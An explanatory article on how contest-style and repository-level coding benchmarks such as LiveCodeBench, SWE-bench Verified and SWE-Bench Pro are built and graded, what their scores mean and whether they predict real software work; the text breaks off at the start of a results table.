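# Contest-Style and Repository-Level Coding Benchmarks: What Each Measures and Whether Results Carry Over to Real Software Work

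## Two ways of testing whether a model can program

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, with a procedure for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text, including code). Most coding benchmarks belong to one of two families. A contest-style benchmark consists of self-contained algorithmic problems like those in programming competitions. The model writes one program from scratch, and the program has to produce the right output for inputs the model never saw. A repository is the store in which developers keep a project's files and their history, and a repository-level benchmark consists of tasks inside an existing software project with many files, dependencies on other software and its own tests. Companies that release models publish scores of both kinds, and engineers choosing a model treat them as evidence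 of how useful it will be at work. Whether the scores support that conclusion is harder to determine than it looks, because the two kinds of task have little in common beyond requiring the model to write code.

### A task from each family

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reprints a problem called Backspace from Codeforces, a website that runs weekly programming competitions. Someone types out a string of letters, s, but may press backspace instead of any letter, which deletes the last remaining letter. The program must print YES if this person can end up with a second string, t, and NO otherwise. For example, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb".

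The strings can be 100,000 letters long, and the program has two seconds to run. Trying every combination of keystrokes would work on the short examples but take far too long on a long string. A faster program starts from the end. If the last letters of s and t match, it keeps them and moves to the pair before. If they don't, the typist must have pressed backspace there, which removes that letter of s and the one before it, so the program skips both. This takes one pass through the strings and about 25 lines of code. Codeforces rates the problem as medium.

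The other task began as a real complaint about Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for software. With a certain setting switched on, Sphinx did not properly format a section headed "Other Parameters". On GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, such a report is called an issue. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this one into a test item for *SWE-bench*. The model gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the repair, and has to change the project to fix the problem. This is called issue resolution, and it is the most common repository-level task. The model answers with a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The patch that the human developers wrote is called the gold patch.

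The Sphinx tasks in SWE-bench involve about 423,000 lines of code on average, and the gold patches change about 31 of them. On one of these tasks, SWE-Llama, a model trained by Jimenez and colleagues, edited the correct function but rewrote it as if a setting were always on. A related function in the project already handled this correctly by checking the setting first. The task required noticing how the project already did things, not devising a difficult algorithm.

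### Marking by running the code

Both kinds of benchmark grade a program by running tests that compare what it does with what it should do. Earlier researchers had often compared the program's text with a reference solution instead. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI explain that this fails because two correct programs can look nothing alike. When they graded their own model's programs by textual overlap, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. They add that developers also judge code by tests, which new code usually has to pass before a team accepts it.

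For a contest problem, a test is an input with its expected output, and the program must get every one right within the time limit. Marking a patch takes more machinery. In SWE-bench the marking software resets the project to its state just before the human repair, adds the tests that the developers wrote along with that repair, applies the model's patch and runs the test files. Two groups of tests count:

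- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in. They check that the model fixed the reported problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch. They check that the model broke nothing that used to work.

An average task has about nine fail-to-pass tests, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour still works. A patch gets no credit if any of these tests fails or does not run. In the Sphinx example, a test that builds documentation with the setting switched off exposed the mistake. The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not to grade someone else's, which matters for everything built on this scheme.

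The headline figure is usually pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves with one attempt at each. Chen and colleagues used a more general measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For each problem, they drew n answers, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then averaged over the problems. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n. Results depend heavily on k. If 20 of 200 answers to a problem are right, the problem contributes 10% to pass@1 and about 66% to pass@10. Codex, the model in their study, scored 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The one-attempt score is usually closer to what someone using a model at work would experience, because they have no answer key for identifying the correct attempt.

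### What stands around the model, and what came before the test

A repository score also depends on software other than the model. In the first SWE-bench experiments, the model could not browse the project's files. Instead, a search program picked files whose words matched the issue and pasted them into the model's input. Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues this way. The same model resolved 4.8% when given exactly the files that the gold patch edits.

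Models now usually do repository-level tasks through a harness, software that supplies prompts and tools (such as file search and a test runner) and runs a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. A repository-level score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, so scores from different harnesses are not a clean comparison of the models.

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text and code. They then continue with post-training, either on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good results (reinforcement learning). Each version of the model saved along the way is called a checkpoint. Tests are useful in training too, because the software that marks a benchmark can also assign rewards. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes synthesising checkable coding tasks on a large scale, each paired with an environment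 in which the code runs, and training the model on them. This is legitimate, but the model is practising on tasks very like those in the benchmarks. Contamination is a different and cruder problem, in which the training data contains the benchmark's own problems or solutions.

### Where the two families came from

Chen and colleagues released HumanEval in 2021. It has 164 problems, each requiring a model to write a short Python function from a brief description, such as a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, their source of training data, already held solutions to many published ones. The same year, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from contest and practice sites in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, ranging from counting vowels to olympiad questions. Li and colleagues released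 CodeContests in 2022, in which every training problem is older than every evaluation problem. Their system AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the held-out problems with up to ten submissions for each, so that figure is not a pass@1 score.

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues objected that existing benchmarks mostly held self-contained problems solvable in a few lines of code, so they built SWE-bench from 2,294 issues in 12 popular Python projects. SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 issues, came out in 2024 and became the standard repository-level test.

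The benchmarks' designs have lasted much better than their early scores, which don't show how well today's models perform. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that success rates on HumanEval have risen from single digits to over 95%.

### How a score becomes a claim

In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released a model called Qwen3-Coder. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), most of them at the programming-tools company JetBrains, follow what happened to its scores in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. The announcement gave results on eight coding-related tasks, five of which were issue resolution in the style of SWE-bench. The team summarized the results as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks", a line Willison (2025) quoted the same day in *Qwen3-Coder*. Agentic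 tasks are those a model carries out in many steps, using tools. Alibaba Cloud's press text, *Alibaba Unveils Cutting-Edge AI Coding Model Qwen3-Coder*, stretched the claim to everything from generating new code to debugging entire codebases.

A week after the release, Digital Applied's blog post *Chinese AI Models Beat GPT-4* (2025) claimed that "Qwen 3 Coder leads at 67% on SWE-bench", but its own table lists two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 at over 71%.

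Shibaev and colleagues call the difference between what a benchmark measures and what people conclude from it the "meaning gap". They think each step in the Qwen3-Coder story is understandable on its own, and that seems right, since even the bad blog post starts from a real number. But that number was a share of 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, 46% of them from the web framework Django, and by the end people were using it to say who is winning at coding.

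*Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B*, a results page from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists the same model at 27% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks on which the best score of any model is 85%. This does not refute the 67%, since the tasks are different, the best score may well belong to a much newer model, and two rivals from the same summer scored only 27% and 33%. But a reader who had seen only "exceptional performance" in coding would not have expected a score of 27%.

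Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure (the construct). The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a personality trait directly and have to ask whether answers to a questionnaire reflect it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the idea to language models, noting that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine-learning conferences for *Measuring what Matters*, and warn that where construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

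Shibaev and colleagues list several possible reasons for a jump in a model's SWE-bench Verified score. The model may have become better at software work in general, or only at resolving issues. Its developers may have fitted it, perhaps unintentionally, to the benchmark's format and harness. The training data may have been contaminated. These causes can also combine, and the score alone doesn't show which ones are responsible. They do not conclude that benchmarks are useless. A large, consistent gap between two models is a reasonable sign that one is better. Scores are a less reliable guide when someone has to choose between two models that score similarly, which is when people look at scores most closely.

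### Three questions about transfer

Strictly speaking, transfer occurs when a model's improvement on one kind of task carries over to another kind it did not train on. In arguments about coding benchmarks, people use the word for three questions that need different evidence.

Researchers check whether the same models lead on both kinds of test by running many models on both and comparing the two rankings, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A high correlation is useful to a buyer who has only one of the two scores, but it is weak evidence of a shared programming skill. Kearns found on a public leaderboard that model size was the dominant predictor of results, so large models may lead both rankings because of their size.

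To test whether training on one kind of task raises scores on the other, researchers can post-train a model on one kind and compare its scores on both before and after. Correlations between scores can't settle this question. Shibaev and colleagues ran this test for repository training and saw little carryover to contest tasks, but the result could differ with another model or training recipe, or when the training is on contest tasks instead.

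Evidence on whether a high score predicts work that developers would accept has to come from people, ideally the maintainers who decide what goes into a project. Jimenez and colleagues conceded in the original SWE-bench paper that passing tests is not enough, because generated code was often "less comprehensive, efficient, or readable" than human-written code. The models they examined tended to write primitive Python, ignore helpful code already in the project, and pay little attention to its style. None of these faults lowers a patch's score if the tests pass, but any of them could lead a maintainer to send the patch back.

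## How to read a score on a contest-style benchmark

A contest-style benchmark takes its problems and most of its marking rules from programming competitions. Its makers still choose which contests to draw on, who writes the hidden tests, which programming language to use, and how many attempts to count. These choices affect scores a lot. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B solved 57% of the problems on one contest-style benchmark and 26% on another.

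### From problem statement to verdict

*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 456 problems from school olympiads and university contests. A typical problem statement has a description, the input and output formats, a few worked samples, the permitted range of the data, and limits on time and memory.

The ranges determine which algorithms will work. In the Backspace problem, the strings were too long to try every combination of keystrokes. Experienced contestants often read the ranges first for hints about the kind of solution the problem's author had in mind.

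The judge (the marking software) compiles the program, runs it on tests that the contestant can't see, and returns a verdict: accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded, runtime error if the program crashed, or compile error if it didn't compile. Most benchmarks count every verdict except "accepted" as zero, so a program that runs too slowly on its last test scores the same as one that doesn't compile.

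A contest-style score depends on how thorough the tests are. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 232 problems from China's National Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams. It marks programs with the organisers' complete test sets, which average about 32 tests per problem. Every model scored higher when marked on only some of the tests, because wrong programs passed.

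Many contests never publish their tests, so benchmark makers have to write their own. For AetherCode, the team gathered at least five correct and twenty incorrect human solutions to each problem and checked whether the tests distinguished them. Automatically generated tests rejected 89.9% of the incorrect solutions. Then 67 experienced competitors wrote more tests until none of the incorrect solutions passed. The tests on long-established judging sites also miss errors. In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models look for faults in human programs that had received full marks on a practice site, and the best models found errors in over 5% of them.

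The programming language also affects the result. On OJBench, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 46% of problems when it wrote C++ and 33% when it wrote Python. C++ programs run much faster, so a sound algorithm written in Python can still exceed the time limit.

### Where the problems come from

LiveCodeBench, the most widely quoted of these benchmarks, continuously adds new problems from LeetCode (a site for practising interview questions), AtCoder (a Japanese contest site) and Codeforces, according to Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark*. Because the problems have publication dates, testers can guard against leaked answers by using only those published after a model's training data ends.

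LiveCodeBench Pro is harder and draws on Codeforces, the ICPC and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for school students. Olympiad medallists label each problem by the kind of algorithm it needs, and for *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) they also went through the models' failed programs line by line. The benchmark has no tests of its own for Codeforces problems and relies on that site's judge.

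A percentage means little until the reader knows which benchmark it comes from, because the same model can score very differently on two contest-style benchmarks. Qwen3-235B scored 57% on LiveCodeBench and 26% on OJBench, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% and 39%.

### What a rating adds

Ratings are meant to take the difficulty of the problems out of the score. Codeforces places contestants and problems on one scale, much like the Elo system in chess. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a leaderboard page, puts a novice at about 800 and the best humans at about 3800. If a contestant has rating R and a problem has rating D, the chance that the contestant solves it is

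P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R) / 400))

Suppose a contestant rated 2700 attempts a problem rated 2400. D − R is −300, and dividing by 400 gives −0.75. Ten to the power −0.75 is about 0.178, so P is 1/1.178, or about 85%. If the two ratings are equal, the chance is 50%, and if they are swapped, it is about 15%. Only the difference between the ratings matters, and each 400 points in the contestant's favour multiplies the odds of success by ten.

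To rate a model, a tester uses this formula to find the value of R that makes the model's solved and unsolved problems most likely, given each problem's rating. A model that solves 85 out of 100 problems rated 2400 gets a rating near 2700. LiveCodeBench Pro's method also starts from an assumption about where ratings usually lie. Without that assumption, a model that solved every problem would have an infinite rating.

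Codesota lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2176, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 2887. By the formula, GPT-5 would solve a 2400 problem about 22% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 94% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro would still fail a 3500 problem 97% of the time.

All this assumes that one number can capture how hard a problem is for both people and models, which is doubtful. Codeforces rates problems by how human contestants did on them. The medallists who examined models for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025 found that the models did well on problems that mainly need a lot of careful code, and poorly on those that depend on subtle reasoning or many special cases. Two problems that are equally hard for people can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so the model's rating depends on the mix of problems in the test.

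### Attempts, tools and computing power

A rating or percentage also leaves out the resources the model used to get it. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports these in unusual detail. One of its models is Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, a small model that the NVIDIA team post-trained on contest problems.

Researchers tested a model on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which had six problems worth 100 points each. The IOI splits each problem into subtasks with different limits, so a program too slow for the full problem can still earn some of the points. With one answer per problem, the model averaged 291 points out of 600, well below the 438.3 needed for a gold medal. When the researchers used all 50 submissions the contest allows per problem, it averaged 468.

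The score of 468 came from a five-round procedure. In each round, the model writes up to 200 candidate programs for a problem, and software picks ten that differ as much as possible and submits them. The subtask scores then go into the model's prompt for the next round. The 50 submissions for a problem can therefore come from as many as 1,000 programs. Both 291 and 468 are fair descriptions of the model, but only 291 is a one-attempt score.

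Extra attempts help even without feedback. On OJBench, o4-mini's C++ score rose from 46% to 61% when a problem counted as solved if any of eight answers was correct. Tool use can be just as easy to miss. When OpenAI and Google announced their results from the 2025 ICPC World Finals, Willison (2025) could not tell at first whether the models had been able to run their code. Ten days later he added that an OpenAI researcher had confirmed that OpenAI's system could run code but had no internet access.

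Extra attempts can raise a contest score enough to justify using a less accurate model. Before the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues compressed their larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, by storing its numbers less precisely. Its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8%, but it produced text 3.7 times faster, and they judged that the additional candidate solutions were worth more than the lost accuracy. This was a sensible trade for winning a contest, but a programmer who asks for one answer at a time would want the uncompressed model.

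### Finding the algorithm and coding it

To solve a contest problem, a model has to find an algorithm that is correct and fast enough, then implement it without mistakes. A failed test doesn't show which step went wrong. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) separated the steps using editorials, the explanations of the intended solution that organisers publish after a contest.

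They took 83 problems from seven contests and university exams that the big practice sites do not host, and gave them to 19 models in three ways. In one run the model saw only the problem. In another it first wrote its own editorial and then coded from that. In the last it received the official editorial along with the problem, so that, in principle, only the coding was left to do. These are the shares of problems solved at the first attempt:

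| | Problem only | Own editorial first | Official editorial given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| Average, hardest third of problems | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 13.3% | 10.8% | 28.9% |

Making the models plan first had no effect on average, presumably because a model that plans badly then codes a bad plan. Giving them the official editorial, which explains the solution, helped a great deal. GPT-5 solved 69 problems with it, up from 56, which removed about half of its 27 failures. Still, the average model failed on 62% of the problems even with the editorial, and Hadhoud and colleagues conclude that coding is itself a substantial bottleneck.

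Tests that give models the official editorials probably overstate somewhat how often models fail at writing the code rather than at solving the problem. Editorial writers address trained contestants and can leave out steps that such readers will fill in, so working from an editorial still takes some problem solving. In the same tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 45.8% of the problems from its own editorials and only 43.4% from the official ones, which should not happen if the official editorials supplied everything except the code. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and the balance between the two kinds of failure may have shifted since.

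Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, examined what failed problems have in common. They ran six models on 175 LiveCodeBench problems and measured the complexity of each reference solution, for instance by its length and its number of branches and function calls. Models tended to fail more often on problems with more complex solutions, and some of these measures could each account for up to 32% of the variation in how many models failed. The researchers found no significant link on three other benchmarks of short programming tasks. Reference solutions in one of these, HumanEval, average about 6 lines, compared with 30 in LiveCodeBench.

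Harder problems tend to need longer programs, so this correlation can't show whether models get lost in long programs or just fail on harder problems. Sharifloo and colleagues examined the 35 LiveCodeBench problems that no model had solved and found flawed or incomplete algorithms in 31 of them. In 20, at least one model had mistaken the problem for a more familiar type. Ten involved formatting errors, including one where the expected answer was a number in quotation marks and the models left the marks out.

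So a contest score measures both skills, mostly on programs of a few dozen lines. Neither study provides much evidence about code that has to fit into an existing codebase.

### Contests without a right answer

AtCoder's heuristic contests last for hours and set optimisation problems too hard to solve exactly, such as planning efficient routes. The judge scores each program on how good its solution is, and contestants use the score to improve their programs and resubmit. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* introduces ALE-Bench, a benchmark that the Tokyo company built from these contests with AtCoder.

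ALE-Bench is a partial exception to the one-shot format. It rewards a model for improving its own work over a long period, which is closer to how people develop software. The program is still self-contained, though, and nobody else has to read or maintain it.

Graded scoring can separate two entrants who would both have passed under pass/fail marking, as in the final of the 2025 heuristic championship. According to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025), the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, scored about 1.81 trillion points after ten hours and OpenAI's model scored about 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%.

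Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* page marks the results of 102 models on 40 problems as pass or fail. A program passes if the judge accepts it, so a legal but poor solution can pass. The table lists o4-mini, from 2025, at 0.98, the much newer Claude Fable 5 at 0.96, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, at 0.92. A reader who mistook these figures for actual ALE-Bench scores would conclude that models had hardly improved.

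AI agents improved very quickly in heuristic contests. Sakana AI's agent (a model running in a harness) placed 21st among more than 1,000 people in a live contest. Sakana AI reports that it later won a four-hour contest, ahead of 804 people, with an algorithm that did better than the one the organisers had in mind. The agent used several companies' models, so the win can't be credited to any single model.

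### Where the strongest systems stand in late 2026

The best AI systems now beat the best human contestants. In July 2026 OpenAI entered both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational championship in Tokyo. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem they hoped would suit humans. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Psyho as saying the system "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score.

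The algorithm division uses the usual kind of contest problem, which has an exact solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. The system spent about three hours on one of the hardest problems, whereas earlier systems had tended to succeed quickly or not at all. It consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week, and a small harness that let it use more computing power on each problem. An OpenAI researcher said that they could not have solved most of the set six months earlier.

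The IOI followed in August. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that there were nearly 400 contestants and that the top scorer, Xu Qiwen of China, earned 498.27 points out of 600. The gold medal cutoff was 361.12. Ficek and colleagues ran their larger model during the contest, with the same hours, the same limit of 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. It scored 535.4, but the run was not an official entry and the IOI did not supervise it.

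Ficek and colleagues later repeated the contest five times using their standard procedure and scored between 495.0 and 545.8 points, so the worst of these runs would have finished just behind Xu. The live run used up to 760 of NVIDIA's data-centre chips and generated up to 1,800 programs per problem, and they say it should not be read as a contest on equal resources. A year earlier, OpenAI's system had come sixth in a field of 330 at the same olympiad.

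Google DeepMind (2025) solved 10 of the 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals with a version of Gemini 2.5, which would have placed it second among the university teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI solved all 12, 11 with GPT-5 and the last with an experimental model on its ninth submission. The ICPC gives no partial credit. It adds 20 penalty minutes for each wrong submission to a problem that the team eventually solves, but penalty time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems.

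Scores on the fixed benchmarks have also risen. In mid-2025, the best model without tools solved 53% of LiveCodeBench Pro's medium problems and none of the hard ones. People still quote that result, but it is out of date. By September 2026, Ficek and colleagues had measured 83.8% on the whole benchmark, with one attempt per problem, for GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. They did not test the leading proprietary models. Post-training on contest problems raised their own small model's score from 17.6% to 71.6%, so a high score can also come from heavy practice on this one kind of task. They caution that their findings may not hold outside competitive programming.

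The top scores on the original LiveCodeBench are nearly as high as they can go. The testing company Vals AI's archived *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* has Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.5%, and the next ten models are within three points. On a test of about a thousand problems, chance alone can move a score of 90% by a point in either direction. Differences between testers are as large as the gaps in the ranking. Artificial Analysis measured 91.7% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while Vals AI got 88.5% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. LiveCodeBench can still identify a weak model, but the order of its top ten is close to random.

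## How to read a score on a repository-level benchmark

Researchers build most repository-level tasks from the recorded history of real projects. A contest problem already has a statement and a judge, but for these tasks researchers must decide which changes to use, how much to tell the model and which tests to run. Because of those decisions, 60% on one repository-level benchmark can be a much bigger achievement than 60% on another.

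### How an accepted change becomes a task

A developer who wants to change a project on GitHub opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and, if they accept it, merge into the code. Jimenez and colleagues turned merged pull requests into SWE-bench tasks as follows:

1. They chose 12 popular Python projects, because heavily used projects tend to have good documentation and tests, and collected 93,139 pull requests from them.
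2. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it named an issue that it resolved (with a phrase such as "fixes #24") and it changed the project's tests. That left 11,407.
3. They rewound the project's files to how they stood just before the change.
4. They took the text of the issue as the task description and left out anything people posted after the developer's first commit (saved change) towards the fix, because it could give the solution away.
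5. They split the developer's change in two. The edits to test files became the hidden tests, and the remaining edits became the gold patch.
6. They installed the old version, ran the hidden tests, applied the gold patch and ran the tests again. A task survived only if everything installed and ran, and there was at least one fail-to-pass test.

At the end they had 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests.

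When hidden-test grading works well, the test checks exactly what the issue describes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a computer algebra project. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs kernS on that expression and checks the result.

The filters also determine what kind of work the benchmark contains. They exclude a change if nobody reported the problem as an issue or the developer wrote no tests for it. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that this favours small, isolated bugs. Jimenez and colleagues also discarded tasks whose tests call a function or class that the gold patch introduces, because the issue usually doesn't specify its name. That is fair to the model, but it must remove many tasks that involve building something new. The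 filters affected projects very unevenly, keeping one in 20 pull requests from Django but only one in 220 from Flask, another web framework.

Getting old versions of software to install and run is the laborious part. Jimenez and colleagues worked out the steps by hand for each release, but much of this can now be automated. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which an agent works out how to install a project and run its tests, and three other models judge whether each issue is clear enough to act on. From about 580,000 candidates, the pipeline produced 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, mainly for training models.

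### The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified

A task can pass every automatic check and still be unfair. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user points out that a function ignores an option called "copy" and asks whether this is a mistake. The developers decided to retire the option and have the function warn anyone who used it, and the hidden test requires the exact wording of that warning. The developers chose the wording while discussing the pull request, which the model never sees, so even an excellent engineer with the same information would almost certainly fail.

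To remove tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question or reported another serious flaw. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% overall. From the remaining 540 or so, it took as many as it could of those likely to need more than an hour, then added others at random to reach 500.

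GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified in the same harness. Some of that rise could be because the remaining tasks were easier. OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty and found that scores rose within those groups too, which suggests that the reviewers mostly removed tasks nobody could reasonably solve. But vague requests are also normal in software work, and an engineer who gets one can ask what it means. Brand and Denain note that some of the discarded issues might have been solvable with more context.

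The tasks are mostly small repairs. According to Brand and Denain, 87% are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the project would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. The gold patches change an average of 5 lines in the quickest group and 14 in the next.

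The reviewers' time estimates are probably too low. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks are too few to be sure, and the engineers may not have known the projects as well as the reviewers assumed.

Five of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified supply more than 80% of its tasks, and Django supplies far more than any other. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can make small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can make larger changes or work in other languages. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark because of leaked solutions and faulty tests, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

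### Bigger tasks and fuller instructions in SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) was designed to have larger tasks than Verified. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They counted 161 Verified tasks that need only one or two changed lines. Pro excludes changes that small, and its gold patches average 107 lines across four files. No project supplies more than 100 tasks, so none can dominate the score as Django does in Verified.

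The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, but outside testers can use only the 731 public ones, which are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Scale AI keeps 858 similar tasks private so that it can later check whether developers have fitted their models to the public set. The other 276 come from the private code of 18 startups, and models have scored lower on these than on the public tasks. The public projects have copyleft licences, which require people who build on the code to share the result on the same terms. Scale AI hoped this would discourage companies from training on the code, but the licences can't prevent it.

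OpenAI's reviewers removed vague tasks, whereas Scale AI had people rewrite them. For each task, the writers produced a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests call new functions by name, a description of those functions. In one task, the model has to add Google Books as a backup data source for Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The requirements give the exact name of a function the model must write. They also require the program to log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns several matches for one ISBN.

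With these additions, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. With only the problem statement, each solved about 8%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the tests, which reject valid solutions that don't use the expected names and details. That is surely part of the explanation, but a model without the requirements also has to work out what the change should do, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Either way, a Pro score measures how well a model builds to a detailed specification. Deng and colleagues say the standard setting doesn't test whether a model can resolve an ambiguous request.

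### From a single line to a whole program

The smallest repository-level tasks are completion tests such as RepoBench and CrossCodeEval, both from 2023. The model gets a file that breaks off partway, along with code from elsewhere in the project, and has to supply the next line or so. CrossCodeEval uses places where the missing code depends on something in another file. RepoBench covers Python and Java, and CrossCodeEval adds TypeScript and C#. Both mark answers mainly by comparing them with the developer's original code, so a correct line can lose marks for being written differently. The model is also told exactly where to write. These scores are relevant to autocomplete in a code editor but have little bearing on how an agent would do on its own.

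Issue resolution removes that help, because the model has to find the right place in the project on its own. Besides Verified, the SWE-bench site offers Lite, a cheaper set of 300 tasks, and Multimodal, which has 480 issues with visual elements such as screenshots. Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, which *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, lists as C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. A company that writes mostly Java would learn more from a Multilingual score than from a Verified one.

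Adding a feature takes much more code. DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five languages. It is unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview, a model from 2025. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in SWE-Bench Pro and about 33 in the original SWE-bench. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. The benchmark's hand-written tests check what the software does and do not require a particular implementation.

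The most extensive tasks require the model to write an entire program. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the model gets a compiled program and its user documentation, but no source code or internet access, and must write source code that reproduces the program's behaviour. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The median program has about 8,600 lines of code, and most of the programs are written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The model may use any language and design, since the hidden tests check only the finished program's behaviour.

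ProgramBench only loosely counts as a repository-level benchmark, because its tasks don't start from an existing project. But they require models to decide how to organise a program, a part of software work that issue resolution mostly leaves out. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to put everything into one file, unlike human developers.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has just 20 tasks, including reproducing software libraries and cloning products. An average attempt uses 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and some tasks might take an expert up to 400 hours. In Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, agents have 20 hours for each of 34 tasks, one of which is to rewrite the version-control program Git in the language Zig.

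### Where the scores stand

By late 2026 the best models had nearly reached the maximum score on Verified, but they still failed most of the longest tasks. The figures for Verified and Pro below come from the AI companies' own documents, as collected by R&D World (2026). Meta reported the DeepSWE figure for its own model, and LLM Reference lists it in *DeepSWE 1.1*.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Size | High score |
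|---|---|---|---|
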